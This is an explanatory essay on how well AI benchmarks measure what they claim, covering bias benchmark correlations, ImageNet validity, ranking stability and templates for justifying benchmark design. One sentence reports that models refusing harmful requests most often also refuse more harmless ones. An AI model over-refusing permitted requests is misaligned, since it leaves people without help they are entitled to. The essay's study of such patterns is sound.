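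Results on bias support the same conclusion. The average correlation between scores for different groups on one benchmark was 0.72 higher than that between different benchmarks' scores for the same group. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as such, two tests of gender bias should instead agree more than one benchmark's scores for gender and race.

Authors who call a score format "standard" without justifying it therefore leave unexplained a choice that can affect which models rank highest. The finding gives critics a good reason to ask authors to justify their choice, though it doesn't show that any particular format is wrong.

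### The relabeling test

BBQ, the bias test among HELM's targeted scenarios, consists of questions about social situations. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that you can't tell from the text. Desai and colleagues asked whether BBQ's accuracy score belongs with other measures of bias.

Their relabeling test subtracts one average correlation from another, ignoring the signs of the correlations. Suppose a benchmark labeled "bias" has correlations of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 with three reasoning benchmarks, and of 0.6, −0.4 and 0.35 with three other bias benchmarks. The averages are 0.60 and 0.45, so the statistic is 0.15. A positive value means that the benchmark has more in common with the proposed label, here "reasoning", than with its current one.

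These correlations are invented, but 0.15 is the actual result for BBQ-accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. One possible explanation, based on the items, is that a model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype or may have failed to notice that the text gives no answer. For OR-Bench, the statistics ranged from −0.62 to −0.52, so its label fits much better than any of the three alternatives.

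DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, had a statistic of 0.14 in favor of knowledge. Models predict from a list of attributes whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the benchmark compares the predictions for different groups. A model that knows more about real inequality may produce larger differences between groups and get a worse score.

The result for BBQ matters because companies use the benchmark in public reports. Of the 11 recent commercial releases that Desai and colleagues list, three reported BBQ-accuracy, and two of those used no other bias benchmark.

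Still, this isn't enough to conclude that BBQ measures reasoning. The test covers only BBQ's accuracy score, not its separate bias score. The statistic also depends on the comparison group. Bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another, so almost any of them whose scores rise with general ability could look misplaced.

General ability is a problem for the whole study, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. Their openly available models range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and larger models tend to do better on most tests. Among children aged five to fifteen, taller ones usually know more words, but height doesn't measure vocabulary. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that earlier attempts to extract capabilities from benchmark scores often extracted model size instead. A statistical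 model that accounted for size fitted the data better and no longer produced the single dominant factor. Reasoning and knowledge could therefore be different abilities that both improve as models get larger.

The results don't depend on one generation of models. Desai and colleagues split the models into those released before October 2024 and those released later, and eight of the nine main results held in both halves. The ninth, for OR-Bench, kept its direction but was no longer statistically certain with half as many models. All nine also held when a different AI model did the default scoring.

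### Why vague definitions made the results harder to read

If two benchmarks that both claim to measure bias disagree, at least one may be measuring it badly, or they may mean different things by "bias". Desai and colleagues could not tell which when the papers defined their concepts loosely, and they name this as a limitation of their study.

The labels show how much they had to decide for themselves. For two benchmarks on structured data, they quote no stated purpose from the original papers and rely on HELM's classification of the benchmarks as reasoning. TruthfulQA's creators wrote that it measures whether a model is truthful, but its label is knowledge because HELM puts it in that category.

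The bias label is even broader. It includes a benchmark of discrimination in decisions and one of "difference awareness", which rewards models for treating groups differently when the context calls for it. A model that always ignores race and gender might do well on the first and badly on the second, so a weak correlation between them would not be evidence that either is faulty.

The study's appendix lists a system prompt for the difference-awareness benchmark instructing models to answer as if they did not know anyone's protected characteristics. If the team used this prompt for every item, it discouraged the behavior the benchmark is meant to reward and could have weakened the correlations among bias benchmarks.

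Some concepts don't require their components to correlate. Desai and colleagues mention the APGAR score for newborns, which adds up five signs, such as heart rate, that need not rise and fall together. A safety benchmark could likewise combine several separate risks. Its authors would have to say so, because a critic who expects it to measure one trait would otherwise mistake low correlations between the risk scores for a defect.

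Even when a benchmark works well, a missing definition keeps outsiders from being sure what a disappointing result means, though they can still collect scores and calculate correlations.

### Missing reasons as a threat to validity

Liu and colleagues treat gaps in justification as a threat to validity. Their position has practical merit because a designer who hasn't said why a metric should work has no hypothesis to test, so errors are more likely to go unnoticed. The grids for BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM fit this view, since the papers offered evidence far more often for choices they had justified than for the rest.

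A missing reason is a threat to a benchmark, but it doesn't show that the benchmark fails. CrowS-Pairs shows that giving a reason and some evidence doesn't guarantee success either. ECBD also treats each component separately, which may not be enough. Reynolds (2026) explains in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two steps can each have good support without together supporting the conclusion that someone wants to draw. Companies advertised their legal research tools as free of invented information because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found invented information on more than 17% of queries.

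A benchmark paper could likewise have an R in every row of the grid and still give a law firm that wants long memos no reason to rely on the score.

### Validity as an argument about use

If validity belongs to an interpretation of a score and not to the test, someone has to argue for that interpretation. In the approach of the educational researcher Michael Kane, anyone who wants to draw a conclusion has to set out the steps that lead to it and support each one. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this to AI benchmarks with a short formula:

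*M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*

*M*(*F*) stands for the measured scores of a set of models, *A* for additional assumptions and *I* for the conclusion. The scores alone rarely imply the conclusion, so researchers spend most of their effort on the assumptions. They first state the conclusion they want and list the assumptions it needs. They then look for evidence for and against those assumptions and narrow the conclusion where the evidence is weak.

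For ImageNet, the desired conclusion was that lower error rates meant progress in image classification generally. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide this inference into three steps: from the test images to similar new images, from there to other image benchmarks, and from there to the task as a whole. When other researchers recreated the dataset by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, although their ranking stayed the same. About a fifth of the images have several plausible labels, but ImageNet accepts only one.

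ImageNet gives a model five guesses per image because more than one label may fit. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" count as correct, while five sensible labels for the scene may count as an error if the official one isn't among them. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but that claims about absolute error rates need caution.

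On this view, a paper that gives no reasons for its design choices leaves an argument unfinished, and someone else can finish it later. The finished argument may support less than people had assumed, as it did for ImageNet, or it may support one use of the benchmark but not another.

Other theorists treat validity as a property of the test. For them, a test is valid if the trait it targets causes the differences in scores, whether or not anyone has argued for this. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two accounts as compatible, since one is about what validity is and the other is about how people can come to know about it. This seems right, and it explains why a reporting gap matters even when the benchmark is sound, because users have no way to know that it is.

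Freiesleben has since argued that setting out an argument is not enough for words like "reasoning". In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), he calls for a theory that links the capability to other abilities, tasks and outcomes. Without one, "reasoning" means too little for anyone to check. Reynolds replies that many practical conclusions don't need the word. A hospital could test a program on its own records and predict the program's error rate without deciding whether it reasons. But a paper that names a capability in its title makes the larger claim that its benchmark measures that capability, so Freiesleben's objection applies to it.

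### Convention as a way to keep results comparable

Convention can still be a good reason to use a metric, as the history of the field shows. In the 1960s, AI researchers promised to solve problems such as machine translation within a few years. The US defense research agency DARPA paid for much of the work but had no good way to measure their progress. In the late 1980s, DARPA adopted what people now call the Common Task Framework, which combines a specific problem, public training data and a score on data that competitors haven't seen. Freiesleben and Zezulka credit this with laying the foundation for modern benchmarks.

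The arrangement works only if everyone uses the same test and the same metric. A team that replaced accuracy with a better metric could no longer compare its results with ten years of published scores. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, even calls the benchmark the only mechanism that moderates what the field does.

*The Benchmark Trap* warns that a convention can become an accepted truth. RealToxicityPrompts, a common test of toxic language, gets its scores from the Perspective API, and many researchers treat the result as the standard measure of toxicity despite the API's known biases. The API is also due to shut down. New results will then no longer be comparable with old ones, so researchers will lose the main advantage of following the convention.

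Results on the same benchmark are comparable only if the rest of the procedure is also the same. HELM put worked examples in its prompts, and Desai and colleagues did not. The average correlation between their scores was 0.25 on the four format-sensitive benchmarks, compared with 0.74 on the other ten they shared. One of the four, bAbI, includes questions about how to get from one room to another. The prompt asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items needed two, such as "west north", and 47 of the 53 models got all 52 wrong.

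Comparability is therefore a reason to report the conventional metric with its exact settings, and it would be a mistake for each new paper to abandon it. But comparability doesn't justify reporting that metric alone, since a team can also publish a better-justified score to help readers interpret the results.

### Useful rankings without a named ability

A benchmark may not need to measure "reasoning" at all, as long as it ranks models correctly. Moritz Hardt, a machine learning researcher, argues this in *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Hardt accepts most of the usual criticisms of benchmarks and adds that they followed no scientific principles. Benchmarks nevertheless drove progress for decades, which Hardt attributes to rankings carrying over from one dataset to another even though scores do not.

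In image recognition, there is strong evidence that model rankings hold when the images change. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) compares models on the original test images and on newly collected ones. In one version of the new test, each of the 13 best models kept its rank or moved by one place. Other researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. They trained the main models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

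If rankings are this stable, a vague definition or an arbitrary metric may do little harm to a reader who only wants to know which of two methods is better. Many of the empty cells in the grid would not matter to that reader.

Hardt extends this defense to today's language models only with conditions. Their developers train them on huge collections of web text, so outsiders don't know how much each model's training prepared it for a given test. A weaker model may rank higher because its training prepared it better. In benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a weak model to the comparison can also change the order of the top models, and HELM's win rates share this defect.

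Experiments confirm the first concern. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of math problems. The rankings differed considerably when the models took the tests without practice, but became much more alike after each model had a round of practice on the task. The ranking view can still hold, but only if evaluators give every model this practice, which few published leaderboards do.

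*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method that predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its available ones. For pairs of models at least five points apart on a benchmark, the predictions gave the right order 92.1% of the time. Benchmarks evidently share a great deal of information about which models are better. *BenchBrowser* (2026), however, ranks models on existing test items that seem to suit a particular use and compares that ranking with one from a trusted set. The two rankings often disagreed, and sometimes they were unrelated or partly reversed. Small samples don't explain this, because samples of the same size from the trusted set gave fairly stable rankings.

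These findings are compatible if most capability benchmarks reflect the same general ability while particular uses depend on something more specific. The study by Desai and colleagues gives some support for this, since capability rankings agreed across labels while safety rankings often disagreed within a single label. Almost any good capability benchmark would then be enough for comparing two general training methods, but not for choosing a model for one job.

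The ranking view also needs justification. The claim that model A is better than model B goes beyond the test items, so it depends on assumptions about other data, equal preparation and the metric. Freiesleben and Zezulka had to argue for each of these assumptions before accepting ImageNet's rankings. A safety ranking with no named ability can also mislead a buyer. Models that refuse harmful requests most often also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a company running a medical advice line and one running a public image generator may want models from opposite ends of the same ranking.

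## Writing the missing reasons

Benchmark authors can usually supply the missing reasons more easily than anyone else, because they know which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. An adequate reason explains how a choice helps to measure the capability and makes clear what must be true for the explanation to hold, so that others can test it.

### What to write for each component

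The costs in the table are rough estimates for an invented benchmark of 2,000 short questions, assuming a person needs two minutes to check a question and one minute to judge a response.

| Component | What the reason explains | Evidence that would support it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Why the definition suits the intended use, including what it leaves out | Ten intended users describe what they need | 10 hours of interviews, plus analysis |
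| Content | Why a system needs the capability to answer the items | Two people each check the same 200 random items | 13 hours |
| Adaptation | Why the prompt or training lets systems show what they can do | The authors repeat the test with two other prompts | Three times the computing cost |
| Assembly | Why the selected items are enough for the intended comparison | A power calculation | Minutes, but it may show that the benchmark needs more items |
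| Metric | Why better responses get higher scores | Two people each judge 300 responses without seeing the scores | 10 hours |
| Aggregation | Why the weights reflect the parts of the capability | The authors recalculate the ranking with other plausible weights | Minutes |

A reason for the definition should start with the people who will use the score. A team that tests contract reading for law firms might leave out drafting because the firms only want help finding clauses. Interviews could show that the firms want more than that.

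Checking a sample of items can reveal faulty questions. If the two readers find none among 200, the share of faulty questions in the whole benchmark is probably below 3/200, or 1.5%. But a set of sound questions may still cover too little. *BenchBrowser* presents a search tool that finds existing benchmark items for a described use in about five seconds. It finds far fewer items for programming in Go than in Python. Authors who test only Python but claim to measure programming in general would have to explain why Python is enough.

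Evidence about coverage doesn't answer every question about a benchmark. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) uses the example of Mathematical Olympiad problems as a test of reasoning. Evidence that the problems cover the relevant kinds of reasoning doesn't show whether scores on them predict scores on other reasoning tests.

How to justify a prompt depends on the purpose of the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union, gives guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends scoring all systems the same way, but allows different prompts if the aim is to find out what each system can do at its best. Authors should therefore state whether they are comparing systems under identical conditions or at their best.

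A power calculation shows how many items a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between systems that score 80% and 82%, at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about 6,000 items per system. This assumes each system answers a separate set. The team needs fewer if both systems answer the same items and tend to miss the same ones. A team that has only 1,000 items could instead explain that it wants to distinguish systems about five points apart.

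Metrics with similar names can suit different uses. Programming benchmarks often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes the tests. A stricter metric, pass^k, is the chance that all *k* attempts pass. If a system succeeds on 80% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, but its pass^3 is 0.8³ = 51.2%. A programmer who can try several suggestions may care about pass@3, while a company whose customers rely on every answer needs pass^3.

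Both metrics assume that code that passes the tests is correct. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* cites a survey of 572 programming benchmarks, 84.2% of which did not consider test coverage (how much of the code the tests check).

The way a benchmark aggregates scores can change which system ranks first. Suppose system A scores 90% on one skill and 60% on another, while system B scores 70% and 76%. With equal weights, A leads by 75 to 73. If the second skill counts for 60% of the total, B leads by 73.6 to 72. The authors should then either justify equal weights by referring to the capability being measured or report that the ranking depends on the weights.

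### A bare description, rewritten

Here is a bare description from an invented paper:

> We test reading comprehension with 2,000 yes/no questions about short passages and report accuracy.

The authors could replace it with this:

> We measure whether a system can work out what a short English passage implies. We use yes/no questions because they can cover facts that the passage implies but never states, whereas a system can often copy the answer to a question about a name or a date. We report accuracy because a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" are both misreadings and equally serious for our purpose. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so a system that always gives the same answer scores only 50%. To check our assumption that systems need the passage to answer, we gave five systems the questions alone. They scored between 51% and 58%, compared with 74% to 86% with the passages. The score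 of 58% probably came from prior knowledge or clues in the wording. A score of 80% may mean that a system correctly interpreted only 60% of the passages and guessed on the rest. All the passages come from an encyclopedia and have fewer than 200 words, so the scores do not measure how well a system reads contracts.

The test could have shown that the questions were a poor test of reading. If the systems had scored 75% without the passages, the authors would have had to replace many of the questions. The test also takes only 10,000 extra responses and no human labor.

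The explanation of the 58% score is warranted because a system that guessed on all 2,000 questions would score within about two points of 50% nearly every time. If the system knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed the rest, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.58, so *k* is 16%, or 320 questions that wouldn't test reading for this system.

Stating the reason for using accuracy also helps readers with a different purpose. A pharmacy might want a system that reads leaflets and answers whether two medicines are safe together. A wrong "yes" is much more dangerous to its customers than a wrong "no", so the pharmacy can see from the stated reason that accuracy, which counts both errors equally, is the wrong metric for it.

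The passage makes some claims without supporting them. The authors still have to show that the questions ask about implied facts, which they could do by categorizing a sample of them, as Clark and colleagues did for BoolQ. They would also need to check the answer key. If they have done neither, it would be better to say so in the paper than to leave it out.

### What to include under "Justify construct validity"

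The review by Bean and colleagues includes a checklist for benchmark authors. Under the heading "Justify construct validity", authors should do four things:

- explain the benchmark's relevance to the capability with real-world applications
- give a clear rationale for the tasks and metrics that refers to the definition of the capability
- compare the benchmark with existing tests of similar capabilities
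- discuss its limitations and the trade-offs in its design

The rationale for tasks and metrics comes closest to a reason that would get an R in the grid. An application explains why someone might want the score, but it doesn't show that the score is accurate. For example, a set of tax questions could matter to every accountant and still have a scoring program that rejects correct answers.

A paper's comparison of its benchmark with other tests often describes only what is new. The comparison becomes evidence if the authors run the same systems on the benchmark and on another test, and check whether the results agree where they should.

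Bean and colleagues describe a trade-off between answer formats. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but systems can exploit the format and people rarely use AI that way. Free-text answers are more realistic but harder and more expensive to score. An author who chose multiple choice to save money could say so and add that, with four options, a system can get 25% by guessing.

These four items don't mention prompts or aggregation, and they don't require evidence. Much of the evidence comes under other headings of the checklist, where authors should measure the effect of strict answer formats, justify the benchmark's statistical power and analyze errors. For instance, if an error analysis shows that most wrong answers on a reasoning test are formatting mistakes, the metric needs to be improved.

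Bean and colleagues recommend using the checklist early, while the design can still change. They accept that practical trade-offs will sometimes keep a benchmark from satisfying every item. They recommend publishing the completed checklist as an appendix that explains each skipped item, so that users can judge whether the benchmark meets their needs. Transformer quotes an academic reviewer of the study who called the recommendations "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper", applied to AI.

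### How GSM8K does on the checklist

Bean and colleagues demonstrated the checklist on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. Its creators attribute the problems' difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest measuring how much each contributes, for example by labeling how much of each skill every problem requires.

Arithmetic is another complication, since a system can reason correctly and then miscalculate. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator, but other teams may not. Bean and colleagues would let systems answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates. A system that wrote "3 × 17 + 4" would then get credit without calculating the answer, 55.

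They also found no error analysis in the GSM8K paper. When other researchers later tested systems on similar new questions, scores dropped significantly, probably because the original questions had leaked into training data.

On justification, Bean and colleagues credit GSM8K's creators with describing how it differs from earlier math datasets in quality and scale. They recommend also discussing how math problems relate to logical reasoning in general. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school math, but that claims about logical reasoning need more clarity.

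The verdict seems fair, but the assessment is a poor model for authors. Better quality and larger scale are reasons to prefer GSM8K to older datasets, but they aren't evidence that it measures reasoning. The assessment also doesn't address why exact match is a suitable metric, although the checklist calls for a rationale for metrics.

That rationale could be short. Each problem has one numerical answer, and a system that takes every step correctly should reach it. The assumption is that faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right number. One person could test this assumption in about seven hours by reading the working behind 200 correct answers at two minutes each.

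### Templates for facts and templates for reasons

In *BenchmarkCards*, Sokol, Daly and colleagues (2024) propose one of two documentation templates with that name. Theirs is a standard form with 30 fields, including the benchmark's goal, data source, metrics, calculation and limitations. They write that users need to know why a benchmark "was designed in a certain way", but the form has no field for explaining this. The closest are a field for quality checks and an invitation to document assumptions about the risks that the benchmark covers.

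Their sample card for RealToxicityPrompts, the test of toxic language, shows the difference. Its limitations include the benchmark's heavy reliance on automatic toxicity detection, which can misclassify text. The warning is useful, but a reader still doesn't learn why the creators considered the method good enough.

The other template comes from *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026). Benchmark designers answer factual questions, such as who wrote the examples and whether each one is a single prompt or a conversation. A hospital or other user then notes in a second column whether the same conditions hold in its own setting.

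Raman and colleagues apply this to a study in which language models identified medical conditions with 95% accuracy from complete descriptions written by doctors. When members of the public used the models to assess a case, accuracy fell to 34%, no better than for people without a model. Raman and colleagues break down the difference by changing one condition at a time:

| Condition | Accuracy | Drop |
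|---|---|---|
| Doctors write a single complete prompt | 95% | |
| Patients write a single prompt | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients have a conversation with the model | 64% | 19 points |
| Users make the final decision | 34% | 30 points |

The size of each drop depends on the order of the changes, and Raman and colleagues do not expect the numbers to carry over to other cases. Still, the example shows that a plain fact can reveal an assumption, even if the designers never explain their choice. A hospital that reads "single prompts only" can tell that the score is weak evidence of how a model performs in conversations.

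Writing out the reasons also shows which evidence is hard to get. A team can test the effect of patients' wording by collecting sample questions. It has to run an experiment with people to find out what they do with the answers, and it may need a clinical trial to show a link to their health. A benchmark author who can't run these studies should limit the claim to the model's answers.

The 2025 guidelines for software engineering have the strictest requirements of the three for giving reasons. Researchers must briefly justify every benchmark and metric in the paper itself, not just in supplementary files, and must discuss whether each choice is valid. They must not justify a metric only by citing its use in earlier work, though they should still report established metrics whenever possible.

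The guidelines are weaker on evidence and item selection. Researchers "should" define the capability, justify how they sampled the problems and analyze errors, but none of this is compulsory. The guidelines also apply to anyone who uses a benchmark in a study, so a team that borrows one has to explain why it suits the new purpose.

| Template | Facts | Reasons | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Definition, scope, sample size | Tasks, metrics, statistical power, changes to reused data | Error analysis, tests for leaked items, checks of automatic scoring |
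| Sokol and colleagues | Nearly all of the 30 fields | No specific field | One field on quality checks |
| Raman and colleagues | All of the designer's answers | None, but the facts reveal assumptions | Tests before deployment, separate from the card |
| *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* | Structure, data sources, collection dates | Required for every benchmark and metric | Error analysis and repeated runs, recommended |

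Authors who want a prompt for every component can use the worksheet by Liu and colleagues, which has separate questions for reasons and evidence. They could then put their answers in a card, where users will find them more quickly.

### Official guidance and conference rules

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science repeats the four justification items almost word for word. Bean and colleagues wrote the items for people who create benchmarks, but the guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing ones. An evaluator who picks BoolQ would therefore have to justify using accuracy, which the BoolQ paper never did.

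Evaluators should also record whether a benchmark measures the capability directly, is only related to it, or predicts a later outcome. If it is only related, they should use expert knowledge and realistic use cases to gather evidence for the connection.

Under the guidance, the choice to score automatically needs its own explanation. Evaluators who want a program to do the scoring may end up testing abilities that are easy to score instead of the one they care about. If they automate the scoring, they should compare the scores with human judgments on a representative sample.

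The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to show that their model evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results carry over from the test to real conditions, so a developer can't show it just by describing the test.

In the United States, NIST published its draft on benchmark evaluations for voluntary use in January 2026 and took comments until March 31. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), evaluators should document the capability, the intended use and whether the benchmark is a direct measure or a proxy, and should avoid claims beyond what the benchmark covers. Elsewhere, NIST lists the mismatch between claimed capabilities and what benchmarks measure as an open question in AI measurement.

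Conference rules are easiest to enforce when they concern facts. For 2026, NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, renamed its track for datasets and benchmarks "Evaluations & Datasets" and widened its scope to treat evaluation as a subject of research. The NeurIPS hosting guidelines require authors who submit a dataset to describe it in Croissant, a machine-readable format. The description must include information on responsible AI. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) warn in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that reviewers will see a flag if this information is missing.

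Authors can check the file with a program that looks for missing fields and formatting errors. A rule about reasons depends on reviewers, because such a program can't assess whether a reason is good. The Neurosymbolic AI Journal's *Special Call for Neurosymbolic Benchmark Papers*, which had a May 2026 deadline, took that approach. One of its criteria was the clarity and completeness of the description, including "(theoretical) justification for the design".

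### Do templates change what authors write?

No study seems to compare the reasons benchmark authors give with and without a template. Sokol and colleagues interviewed potential users and asked benchmark creators to check cards about their own work. They report that the cards made documentation clearer and helped users tell similar benchmarks apart, and that creators viewed them favorably. But a program had drafted the cards from published papers, so the study could show whether people like the format, not whether authors who have to fill in a card explain more of their choices.

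An auditor could investigate whether a checklist leads papers to justify more of their design choices by coding papers from one conference before and after it introduces a checklist, along with papers from the same years at a conference without one. Suppose the share of justified choices rises from 30% to 45% at the conference with the checklist and from 30% to 38% at the other. The checklist's apparent effect is 15 − 8 = 7 percentage points.

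With 100 papers in each of the four groups and a standard deviation of 20 points between papers, the margin of error is 1.96 × 20 × √(4/100), or about 8 points. Even these 400 papers would leave some doubt about whether the checklist had any effect. The auditor should remove the completed checklists before coding, so that coders don't know which papers had one and can judge whether the explanations appear in the paper itself.

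Raman and colleagues propose requiring their cards for submissions to benchmark tracks. A conference that adopts the idea could require cards for a random half of submissions in the first year, which would show the effect of the requirement more clearly than comparing different conferences.

### Stock phrases, late reasons and ticked boxes

Writers who are required to give reasons can produce sentences that only sound like reasons. "We chose accuracy because it gives a clear and comprehensive picture of performance" would fit almost any benchmark, and it would still read well with "F1" in place of "accuracy". A reviewer can spot such sentences by imagining them in a paper about something else, where a real reason would usually be false or absurd. For example, "Half of the correct answers are 'yes'" is true of the invented reading benchmark but false of BoolQ, where "yes" is correct about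 62% of the time.

Authors may also think of a reason after making the choice or seeing the results. One sign of this is that the reason didn't influence the rest of the design. For example, authors might say they use questions from real users because invented questions are too easy, but include a third of invented items without comment. Earlier versions of the paper or its repository can also provide evidence, especially if the reason first appears after a change that improved the authors' own system.

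A reason found after a choice was made can still be true, so the reviewer should ask the authors to test it instead of rejecting it. The authors can be open about the order of events: "We chose equal weights for simplicity. We later found that the ranking stays the same under three other sets of weights."

Reviewers can make the problem worse by demanding too many reasons. People often write prompts by trial and error, and the software engineering guidelines tell reviewers not to expect a justification for each word or a "post-hoc rationalized" account of how the authors wrote the prompt. Reviewers should check whether another team could use the same prompts and whether the paper is open about possible bias.

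A box ticked when the paper gives no reason is the easiest of these failures to detect, because the reviewer only has to follow the reference. If a checklist entry reads "Rationale for metrics: yes, see Section 4" and Section 4 contains only a formula, the authors have described the metric without justifying it. A checklist with every box ticked also deserves a closer look, since Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in nearly every paper they reviewed. Conferences could make it harder to tick boxes without giving reasons by having authors paste the sentence that contains the reason next to each box.
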